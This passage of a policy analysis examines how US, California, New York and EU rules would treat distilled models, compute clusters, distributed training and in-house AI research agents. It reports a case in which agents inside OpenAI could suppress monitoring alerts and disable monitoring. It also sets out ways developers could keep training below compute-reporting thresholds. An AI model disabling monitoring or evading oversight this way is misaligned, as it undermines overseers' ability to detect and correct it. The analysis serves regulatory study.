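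Distillation uses computing to train the teacher, to run it and to train the student. Suppose a company has trained a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the teacher uses 5 × 10^11 weights per token. The student uses 10^11 weights per token and learns from 3.3 × 10^13 tokens:

Training the student: 6 × 10^11 × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

Running the teacher: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations

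Running the teacher takes more computing than training the student. This is true whenever the teacher processes all the student's data and uses more than three times as many weights per token. Whether the student is above the threshold depends on which operations count:

| Operations counted | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 5.3 × 10^25 | No |
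| Training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher | 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

### What counts under the order

The executive order does not mention distillation, and only the student's own training clearly counts toward the student's total. The operations used to train the teacher set the teacher's weights, so they count toward the teacher's total, just as the operations used to train a reward model count toward the reward model's.

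The argument for counting the operations used to run the teacher is stronger. If the teacher runs alongside the student, its output goes into every update of the student's weights, much like the attempts in reinforcement learning. If the company ran the teacher months earlier and saved its outputs, they look more like a dataset, and Epoch AI reads the order as excluding the generation of synthetic data. In the example, the total is below 10^26 either way. Counting the teacher's operations would bring it above 10^26 if the teacher used more than 12 times as many weights per token as the student.

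*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that regulators should count the teacher's training as well, because developers will otherwise move computing into exempt activities. Its example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that the paper describes as V3's teacher.

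Counting the teacher's training toward the student's total would close the gap, but it would also cover models that pose little danger. A student with the same teacher would have a total above 2 × 10^26 operations even if it were small enough to run on a phone and its own training took only 10^21. If ten such students shared that teacher, all of the teacher's operations would count toward each student's total. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might prefer to regulate the developer or the whole family of models when a developer has many closely related ones. They would also exempt models that a developer downloads free. Without that exemption, a small company using a published teacher would have to find out how much compute went into training it.

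### Is a student a "copy"?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four kinds of covered model derivative:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software

The limit on fine-tuning has an awkward cost condition. Read literally, it means that a copy that cost $10 million or less to fine-tune is not a derivative, although it would become one once a company combined it with other software.

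All four derivative categories are kinds of copies. A student model that takes none of its weights from the teacher, and may have a different number of layers, is not a copy in the ordinary sense. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the derivative categories could have included distillation, and the bill does define post-training modification broadly, as modifying a covered model's capabilities "by any means". But distillation leaves the teacher's capabilities unchanged and produces a second model.

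California could have replied that a student trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs is functionally a copy, and that courts had to interpret the bill liberally. This reading would make "copy" a very broad term. The web contains a great deal of text written by chatbots, so any new model trained on it would be partly a copy of several others.

Another part of the bill counts against California's argument. It required a developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests address the possibility that someone could use a covered model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way. The legislature had evidently considered models that help build other models, and it did not call the results derivatives. A student model below the thresholds is neither a derivative nor another covered model.

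New York's RAISE Act originally covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, which the National Law Review explains as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The law applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in all, so it left out people who distilled small models cheaply. The student in the example would cost about $28 million to train in 16-bit arithmetic at $2 per H100-hour, and its teacher would cost ten times as much, so the original law would have covered the student. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York has since removed the distillation clause to bring its definition closer to California's.

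### Students that start from the teacher's weights

A company can make a student by pruning, which means deleting the less useful weights from a copy of the teacher and then training the rest, often by distillation, to recover the lost performance. Under SB 1047, deleting the weights is a post-training modification and the later training is fine-tuning. If that training uses 2 × 10^25 operations, the student is a covered model derivative. It becomes a new covered model if the training uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million.

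The order would probably cover a pruned student too. The student keeps weights produced by the teacher's training, so if compute is added across stages of training, the student's total is 2.2 × 10^26 operations.

A company could therefore build two students of the same size and ability and have duties for only the pruned one. It could avoid those duties by starting again from random weights, but this would probably take more compute. DistilBERT, an early student of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and took only 3% as much compute to train. But its developers started it from half of BERT's layers, so it benefited from some of BERT's training.

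SB 1047 doesn't specify how much of a model a developer must reuse for the result to count as a copy. A student model that reuses only the teacher's token embedding table, perhaps 1% of the weights, is surely not a copy, but one that keeps half of the layers probably is. Retraining the student doesn't change whether it counts as a copy, even if every weight changes, because the bill's definition depends on what the model started from.

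Merging a covered model with another model probably also produces a derivative. Elsewhere the bill refers to a covered model combined with "other software, including other models", which suggests the legislature thought of models as software. A developer could argue that averaging two sets of weights leaves no copy of either. Merging two students that both started with new weights does not produce a derivative, even if the same covered teacher trained both.

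### How much computing does a teacher save?

Pistillo and Villalobos allow for up to a tenfold reduction in training compute, so the student in the example might match a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations. They base this on several kinds of results, including some from two reinforcement learning methods. In kickstarting, a trained agent gives demonstrations to a new agent, which may surpass it. In reincarnation, researchers reuse earlier agents to train a new one faster.

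| Example | Comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | Size, compared with its teacher | 7.5-fold |
| Orca | Training compute, compared with ChatGPT | 10-fold |
| MiniMA | Training compute, compared with its teacher | 50-fold |
| Kickstarting | Steps needed to match an agent trained from scratch | 9.6-fold |
| Reincarnation | Compute needed to match the earlier agent | 10-fold to 15-fold |
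| Reincarnation | Compute needed to surpass the earlier agent | 2-fold to 5-fold |
| MiniLLM | Compute needed to match language models trained without distillation | 2.5-fold |

The first three rows are weak evidence for a tenfold saving. They show how much smaller a student was or how much less computing it used, but a student that uses a tenth of the computing and performs worse has not saved 90%. The kickstarting and reincarnation results do make the comparison at equal performance, but for agents that learned by trial and error, not for language models. Only the MiniLLM result compares language models at equal performance, and its best students needed 60% less computing.

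A student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations needs a fivefold saving to match an ordinary model trained with 10^26, the order's threshold. With the 2.5-fold saving, it matches a model trained with half the threshold, and with a tenfold saving, one trained with twice the threshold. The student may well be as capable as a model that the order would have covered, but the evidence for language models doesn't establish that it is.

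A company automating its research also wants successors that are better than their teachers, and using a teacher saves less compute when the successor has to surpass it than when it only has to match it. If training such a successor from scratch would take 3 × 10^26 operations, the two- to fivefold savings found for reincarnation would reduce that to between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, which could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold.

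Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators either cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold for distilled models tenfold, to 10^25 operations. Either rule would cover the student in the example. If the teacher had been trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, only the lower threshold would cover the student.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count toward this total all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

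If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that is not public, it must count the operations used to generate that data, including the operations spent on data it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and all 100 count. If the data is public, the developer doesn't have to count the operations used to generate it, because others may be unable to tell it apart from the rest of the public data. A company could reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors could then use it.

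Under the European Commission's final guidelines, the computing used to train a teacher doesn't have to count. The April 2025 draft had not settled this explicitly. The final guidelines do not specifically mention the computing used to run a teacher for its probabilities, but it almost certainly counts, because those probabilities go directly into updates of the student's weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended this approach for a teacher that no longer changes, counting the computing used to run it but not the computing used to train it.

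The student in the example exceeds the European threshold on its own training alone, but a smaller student might not. If training the smaller student takes 6 × 10^24 operations and running its teacher takes 10^25, the total of 1.6 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold only because the teacher's operations count. The American threshold of 10^26 would not have covered the original student even with its teacher's operations counted, since the total would be 5.3 × 10^25.

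The Commission is stricter about reused weights. If a developer merges models or starts a model from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's total. Erben and colleagues had suggested that a model built from several existing ones should usually count only the largest of their totals, since combining ten models rarely makes one ten times as capable. For ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, their approach gives a total of 10^25, while the Commission's rule gives 10^26.

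One of the Commission's exemptions lets developers leave out computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. If AI agents run the experiments and work out the method themselves, perhaps no human learns the lesson. Read literally, the exemption would then not apply, and the general rule would seem to include the agents' experiments. The Commission probably meant only to separate research from training, but it worded the exemption as though people do the research.

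### Large teachers inside a company

Distillation suits automated research because agents take a lot of computing power to run. The student in the example uses a fifth as many weights per token as its teacher, so a company can run about five times as many copies with the same computing power. Even if the company reports the teacher, it might do most of its research with a student that it doesn't have to report.

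Besides supplying probabilities, the teacher can generate the environments in which a successor trains. Epoch AI describes how the Chinese model Kimi K2 learned partly in environments that other models had generated, including the tools, the tasks and the rubrics for scoring them. A company could use such environments to train many successors. Generating them might take far less compute than training a model, so even a rule that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data could miss most of what the teacher contributed.

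Pistillo and Villalobos also considered an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that a company never releases but uses to train smaller models for sale. Anthropic had three unreleased models in late 2026, though this doesn't show that it used them in this way. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on X that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. This doesn't settle whether they had such a teacher, because a model's training total need not include its teacher's.

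In the example, the company would have had to report the teacher under the order and meet SB 1047's duties before training it, even if it never released the teacher to customers. Pistillo and Villalobos note that enforcement would depend on whether regulators checked for models that companies use only internally.

Regulators would have learned from the reports on the teacher that a very capable model existed, and its test results would have given them a rough idea of what a student that only imitates it could do. But the order did not clearly require the company to report how many students had been distilled from the teacher or how capable they became after their own reinforcement learning.

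Tests of the teacher also would not show whether a student is safe. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) warns that distilled models may inherit a frontier system's capabilities without its safeguards. It was writing about foreign companies that copy American models, but the same could happen inside one company if it trains a student only on research tasks and never teaches it to refuse dangerous requests.

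SB 1047 would have given the developer of a covered model some reason to care about student models distilled from it. The bill's definition of critical harm includes harm that a covered model "materially enabled". If a student helped someone carry out a devastating cyberattack, California could have argued that the teacher model had enabled it. But the state could have made that argument only after the attack, and might not have known until then that the student existed.

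The teacher's report would also become less relevant with each generation. Suppose the company gives the student another 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 6 × 10^25, and it becomes a better researcher than its teacher. The company can then use it to teach the next model. Every later teacher could also be below the threshold, and the government would know only about a model the company no longer used.

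## Would the computing-cluster test have caught what the model test missed?

Both measures also had a test for large computing clusters, which applied regardless of what anyone had trained. By late 2026 the largest AI data centers had 15 to 29 times the capacity needed to meet it, so the test would very likely have covered machines that research agents use. But the government would have learned little about the research, because the order required companies to report only a cluster's location and capacity, and SB 1047 only required operators to check their customers.

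### The two definitions

The order's interim test, as printed in the Federal Register, applied to machines in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". The machines had to be "transitively" connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct link.

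SB 1047 used almost the same definition but did not require the machines to be in a single data center, so machines in two towns could form one cluster if the link between them was fast enough.

BIS's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center and tripled the minimum networking speed. Links of 400 Gbit/s or more are standard in modern data centers (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026), so the higher minimum would mainly have excluded older equipment.

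| | Order's interim test | BIS's proposed rule | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
| Single data center required | Yes | No | No |
| Operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20 | At least 10^20 |
| Who had the duty | Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed the cluster | Americans and American companies acquiring or developing one | Anyone operating the cluster |
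| Duty | Report its existence, location and total computing power | Notify BIS, then answer its questions | Check large customers and be able to shut down their computing |

### How large is 10^20 operations per second?

An H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. To reach the threshold, a cluster therefore needs:

16-bit: 10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

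8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

Neither the order nor the bill specifies the number format. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format that developers can use for training, so 8-bit would count. The choice of format would have mattered for Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that it reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips on September 2, 2024, nine days before BIS published its proposal. That is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, just below the threshold, but almost twice the threshold in 8-bit.

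At a realistic 40% of its maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, rather than 11.6. The largest sites of November 2026 are much faster. Epoch AI measures them in H100 equivalents, using 8-bit speeds, so the threshold is 50,500 on its scale:

| Data center | Owner | Users | H100 equivalents | Multiple of threshold | Time for 10^26 operations at 40% |
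|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 29 | 24 hours |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 20 | 34 hours |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 16 | 43 hours |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 15 | 46 hours |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 15 | 46 hours |

The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about 30 American sites exceeded 50,500 H100 equivalents by June 2026. As algorithms improve, a company can train an equally capable model while staying below the model threshold, but data center growth has pushed more sites above the cluster threshold.

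These figures assume that all the machines at a site form one network, which may be wrong. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center whether or not their owner has networked them together. An owner could also split a site into separate networks that each fall below the threshold, but Colossus 2 would need at least 30 of them.

### Why the workload doesn't matter

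The cluster test measures what a group of machines could do, whereas the model test leaves out the agents' inference and counts each small experiment separately. A cluster used all year to run agents, train thousands of tiny models or distill a successor counts just as much as one in the middle of a huge training run, and so does an idle cluster.

One possible exception is a cluster made up entirely of chips that can only perform inference. It would probably not count, because the order measured capacity "for training AI" and SB 1047 required that a cluster "can be used" for training. A company could run research agents on such chips. But the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon can all train models, and a company that uses the same machines for training, experiments and agents has good reason to buy chips that can do all three.

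### What would the reports have left out?

Suppose two companies own identical clusters. One uses its cluster to answer questions from the public, and the other uses its cluster to run research agents around the clock. Under the order, their reports would differ only in the clusters' locations. If the first company then moved half of its chips to automated research, its report would not change.

Much of the information in these reports is already public. Epoch AI estimates the location, capacity and cost of 99 AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company announcements. For record-setting sites, it expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it covered 44% of global AI computing in September 2026. Mandatory reports would have been more exact and more complete, but they would have contained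 much the same kind of information.

The order also did not require a cluster's owner to name the companies using it. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Oracle would have had to report the Abilene site, but not that OpenAI was its tenant. The order did not define "possesses", so one could argue that a company renting an entire cluster for years also possessed it and had to report it.

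The government could have learned much more under the rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register. After a company gave notice of a cluster, BIS would have sent it questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, and the definition of those models contains no operation count. BIS might therefore have asked about a model that the company was training on the cluster with 9 × 10^25 operations, and about the agents helping to develop that model.

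This is the best argument that the cluster test would have caught what the model test missed. But a company could have refused to answer questions about a smaller model, because BIS wrote that it intended the reporting requirements for dual-use foundation models that met its technical conditions. BIS could have replied that its list of topics was not complete and also included "activities or risks" of concern to national security.

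BIS would also often have been asking the wrong company. At New Carlisle, its questions would have gone to Amazon, which may know little about what Anthropic's agents are doing. Meta could have answered questions about its research at Prometheus, because it both owns and uses that cluster.

Starting automated research on an existing cluster would not have required a new notice either. The proposed rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, not changing what it runs. A company that reported a cluster in October 2024 and had nothing new to report would have confirmed this quarterly for seven quarters, then stopped in July 2026. The largest owners would rarely have gone that long without expanding, so BIS would have had regular chances to question them.

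### Is a company its own customer?

SB 1047 did not require operators to report their clusters. Its duties began when a customer "utilizes compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model". The operator then had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses and times of the customer's access
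- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using "to train or operate" models

If a customer repeatedly used that much computing, the operator had to recheck the information each time. It had to keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request. The maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

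"Sufficient to train" describes an amount of computing, so read literally it covers a customer that uses that amount only for inference. A company that rented enough computing to run tens of thousands of research agents for a year could have been subject to the checks, even if it trained nothing. The operator would also have needed a way to shut the agents down. Neither measure contains another duty that depends on how much inference a company uses.

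But the bill doesn't set a period for adding up a customer's computing. At 40% of maximum speed, a customer with 1,000 H100 chips would take about eight years to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. An operator would presumably have looked at a single contract or project, but the bill doesn't require this.

Even for a customer that clearly qualified, the checks focused on training. If a company planned to train its next model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the operator could correctly conclude that the company did not intend to train a covered model. The bill required the operator to give the state information only if the attorney general asked, and the attorney general would have needed some reason to ask.

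The bill also does not define "customer". In ordinary use, a customer buys something from somebody else, and it would be odd to require a company to record how it pays itself. On this reading, a company that does research on its own cluster has no duties under this part of the bill. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI would have had to check Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor, but not its own researchers.

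A subsidiary that operates a cluster and bills its parent company might formally have a customer. A court could also have read "customer" broadly, because the bill called for a liberal interpretation. Either way, the rule would have achieved little beyond requiring a shutdown capability, since the company would mostly have been confirming its own identity and assessing its own plans.

The order also called for customer checks, but only on foreigners. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own test, a model counted if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 test. These rules would not have covered an American company's research or a foreign customer that only ran agents.

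Better customer checks would still leave gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a customer can divide its work among several cloud providers, and that providers' records don't cover a company's own computers. Software can recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Such software also distinguishes training from other computing, but not research from commercial use. It would not separate an agent designing a training method from an agent fixing a customer's website, because both perform inference.

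### Training spread across many small sites

A cluster test can catch a large training run only if the run needs a large cluster. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, used a simulation to estimate whether a determined and well-funded developer could carry out such a run without one. He limited each site to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, the most a cluster could have without being registered under a proposed international agreement. Only ordinary internet connections linked the sites, and the developer had about two years.

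| Training operations | Rule with this threshold | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary training of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Proposed international agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold using sites with hardware too small for any proposed monitoring rule to cover. But at 10^26 operations, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model no better than one from an ordinary run with about a fifth as many operations. Each site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. Rahman calls the extra cost economically unattractive at present.

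The estimates for the largest runs are also uncertain. Covenant-72B, the largest published model trained with this family of methods, took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman thinks the finding that distributed training can cross the thresholds is robust, but he is much less sure of the exact figures at the top of the range.

The order's cluster threshold is more than 6,000 times higher than the limit in his simulation. A company could stay below it by using several data centers, rather than thousands of sites, with up to about 50,000 H100 chips in each. The order's interim test would cover none of these data centers. SB 1047 and BIS's proposal would have counted them together if fast enough data center networking connected them. Epoch AI reports that training across several campuses is uncommon but developers have demonstrated it on a smaller scale.

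Rahman recommends four countermeasures:

- a registry of AI chips, with a way to verify their location
- rewards and protection for whistleblowers
- a registration threshold for a cluster's memory as well as its speed
- inspections at short notice

Rahman rates a registry and whistleblower programs as highly effective against distributed training by private companies, but less so against governments. A registry works well because distributed training is inefficient and needs more chips. Whistleblower programs work well because installing and maintaining hardware at hundreds of sites takes many people, any of whom could report it. The memory threshold would raise the cost of an undeclared run of 10^25 operations by about half. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, and thinks limits on connection speeds would be an extreme burden on everyone else.

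Some of this would take years, because existing chips lack the features needed to verify their location. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, submitted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute while the order was in force, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to set up a simpler registry to track large collections of computing hardware. A registry would have made it harder to hide a cluster by splitting it up, but it would not have recorded what the chips were doing.

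### Research without a large cluster

Distributed training is inefficient because all the sites work on the same weights and have to keep combining their results. Research agents avoid this problem because each copy can run on a small group of chips and send the others only text and code. Separate experiments don't need to exchange anything while they run. A company could spread both the agents and the experiments across many sites and lose very little efficiency.

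It might not even have to spread them out. The 2,000 experiments in the earlier example used 2 × 10^26 operations in a year. At 40% of maximum speed, they would need a cluster with a capacity of:

2 × 10^26 ÷ (3.16 × 10^7 seconds × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second

That is 16% of the cluster threshold, or about 16,000 H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster just below the threshold could perform almost 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, more than 12 times the threshold for a model. It could train a successor with 9.5 × 10^25 operations in about four weeks, then run agents and experiments for the other eleven months. Neither the model nor the cluster would have reached the order's thresholds.

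The leading companies use far more computing than this, much of it at very large sites, so at least some of their automated research would have run on clusters that someone had to report. A smaller company with more efficient methods might have done similar research without owning or renting a cluster large enough to require a report.

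## If a model is covered, is its use as an in-house researcher regulated?

Under the executive order, a company with a model above the threshold had to tell the government how it built, protected and tested the model, but not how it used the model. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a company to assess the risk of critical harm and adopt safeguards before using a covered model to work on a successor or on the company's ordinary code. Both measures were written to apply to models even if a company never released them.

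### What the order required companies to report

Section 4.2(a)(i), in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required information on three subjects, "on an ongoing basis":

- activities related to training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including how the company protects the training process
- who owns and holds the weights, and how the company protects them
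- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company has done to make the model safer

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing these models or showed an intent to, whether or not they released or sold them. If Anthropic trained its three unreleased models with more than 10^26 operations each, it would have had to submit the same reports on them as on a public model of that size.

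The order left the details of red-team testing to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until NIST wrote it, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not run these tests had no results to report. Skill at AI research was not on the list, though NIST could have added it. Self-replication is the closest subject, because an agent needs some of the same skills to copy itself onto new machines as to run experiments on a cluster, but an agent could be excellent at designing training methods and never try to copy itself.

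### Are the agents part of "developing" a model?

The three subjects do not include use, but the first covers some of the agents' work. Suppose a company uses agent A, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, to design the training of its successor, B, which will take 3 × 10^26. Designing B's training is an activity "related to" developing B, whether a person or an agent does it, so the company's report on B should cover A's work.

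On this reading, the order would have covered automated research whenever it contributed to a successor above the threshold, regardless of the size of the model doing the research. If the company plans to train B with only 9.5 × 10^25 operations, it doesn't have to report on B, and its report on A doesn't have to mention B. If A is below the threshold and B is above it, the company has to report A's work on B, even though it doesn't have to report A itself.

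The government might have learned little from such a report. A company might have written that its engineers design training methods with the help of AI tools, and considered the report complete. The order did not require companies to report the share of research done by AI agents, how much computing the agents used or how closely people checked their work, though the Commerce Department could have asked for these details.

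The company also had to describe how it protected "the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". An agent that can edit training code can damage that process, though the drafters probably had spies and hackers in mind. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI found agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had discovered this could hardly describe its protections honestly without mentioning its agents.

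Even a full report would not have restricted the research. After telling the government that its AI agents had designed a successor model, a company could still have trained that model.

### What SB 1047 required before in-house use

The bill imposed duties in two stages, the first before training. The final text from the California Legislature required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative under the developer's control, so a company would have needed a way to stop all of its research agents.

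The protocol had to cover the risks of operating models as well as developing them. It also had to cover the risks of using one model to modify or create another, which is the closest either measure comes to mentioning automated AI research.

The second stage came before the developer put the model to any use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model". (Complying with state or federal law was also exempt.) The developer then had to:

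- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to it

The company had the same duties before releasing the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the company could not use the model for any purpose outside the exemption.

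California's attorney general would also have learned of in-house use fairly quickly. Within 30 days of the first use outside the exemption, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement assessing the harms the model might cause, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The 30 days could start before any release, and the yearly outside audit did not depend on a release either.

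Other duties fit unreleased models poorly. The developer had to repeat its statement every year only while the model was in "commercial or public use", or available for it. The bill lists commercial or public availability separately from other uses, which suggests that in-house work doesn't count as commercial use, although one could argue that it does when a company has a model design its next product. If it doesn't count, the attorney general might have received only one statement. The developer also had to keep its test records for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. For a model that never becomes available, it is unclear when the five years begin.

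### Which research is exempt?

This table applies both measures to a research agent that is itself above their thresholds:

| What the agent works on | Exempt from SB 1047's second stage? | Reportable under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | Yes, if that is the only purpose | Yes |
| A successor above 10^26 operations | No | Yes |
| A successor below 10^26 operations | No | Probably not |
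| The company's ordinary code | No | No |

An agent's work on its own training is exempt. For example, it may write practice tasks for its next round of reinforcement learning or watch the run for faults. But the word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow. If the agent finds a better way to score attempts and the company also plans to use it on the next model, the work is no longer exclusively for the agent's own training.

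Whether the exemption applies also depends on the amount of training. If the agent helps plan 4 × 10^25 operations of its own reinforcement learning, costing more than $10 million, the result counts as a new covered model under the bill. The exemption probably doesn't apply then, because the agent is helping to train a different model. With 2 × 10^25 operations, the result is only a derivative. On a very literal reading, training a derivative isn't training "the covered model" either, but then the exemption would cover almost nothing after a model's initial training.

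Work on a different successor is not exempt, because "the covered model" most naturally means the model that the company is using. A developer could argue that it means whichever covered model is in training, but elsewhere the bill uses "another covered model" for a different one. The argument fails completely if the successor is below the thresholds, because the successor then isn't a covered model.

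The reason for the exemption supports the same conclusion. Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the legislature added it to avoid a catch-22 in which a developer could not comply without first having complied. A developer has to run a model to assess it, so it can't finish the assessment before the first run. Successors don't raise this problem, because a company can finish assessing agent A before asking it to design B. Similarly, a company would have had to assess a covered teacher model before using it to train a student through distillation, even if the student itself carried no duties.

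Ordinary code is the easiest case, since fixing a company's payment software has nothing to do with training the agent. Software for the company's training cluster is a harder case. The agent may be trained on that cluster, but so are other models, and work that serves both is not "exclusively" related to the agent's training.

### An earlier draft left a gap

The July 3, 2024 version of SB 1047 regulated in-house use less clearly. The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that the ban on risky models covered commercial and public use but did not mention private use, and thought the effect on companies with in-house models was unclear.

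| | Version of July 3, 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk before | Any use | Any use outside the exemption |
| If the risk is unreasonable, no | Commercial or public use | Use outside the exemption |

Foley & Lardner described the ban correctly but missed part of the assessment duty. Its summary lists the assessment as a step before commercial or public use, while the California Legislature's July text required it before "using" a covered model at all. A company would therefore have had to assess an in-house research agent, but could arguably have kept using it even if the assessment found an unreasonable risk.

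The final bill exempted training and evaluation from the assessment and extended the ban to every other use. *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024), by another law firm, Winston & Strawn, also describes the duties as applying before a model is used for anything beyond training or evaluation. For in-house research, this made the final bill stricter than the July draft, although the legislature weakened the bill in other ways that summer. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists many of those changes, such as replacing "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", but does not mention this one.

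Legislators had some reason to care about unreleased models, because a company could lose control of a system before releasing it. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) began with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of losing control of autonomous systems.

### Research or deployment?

Laws that take effect when a company deploys a model are hard to apply to research agents. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines this problem in laws and proposals that came after the order and SB 1047. In their view, an agent that speeds up work on its successor is both research, as the company itself describes it, and an operational system, because the company relies on its work.

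The in-house version may also be more dangerous than the public one. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research and may let in-house systems change code or launch training runs. Tests of a public version with all its safeguards would not show what such a system could do.

SB 1047 avoids part of this difficulty because its rules depend on the purpose of a use, not on whether the use counts as deployment. Suppose a company gives a new model two weeks of real engineering tasks to see how useful it is, and keeps the code that works. This is partly an evaluation, but keeping the code serves a second purpose, so the use is not exempt. The use would probably be exempt if the company threw the code away.

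It is harder to determine when the assessment would have been due. The bill required it "before" a use, but Kwon and Casper argue that a company may go from experimenting with a system to relying on it without a clear moment of deployment. A company might also start using a model before its training is complete. If it plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and starts using a checkpoint after 6 × 10^25, the checkpoint has not had enough training to be a covered model. The pre-training duties already apply because the company plans to cross the threshold, but the duty to assess the model before use arguably does not.

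Models can also change after an assessment. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and fine-tunes it daily through February, so that by March its abilities may be quite different. SB 1047 would have required developers to reevaluate their safeguards and the model's capabilities once a year. A developer that had already filed a statement for the original model would not have had to file a new one for a derivative. The process would have started again only if there was enough fine-tuning to produce a new covered model.

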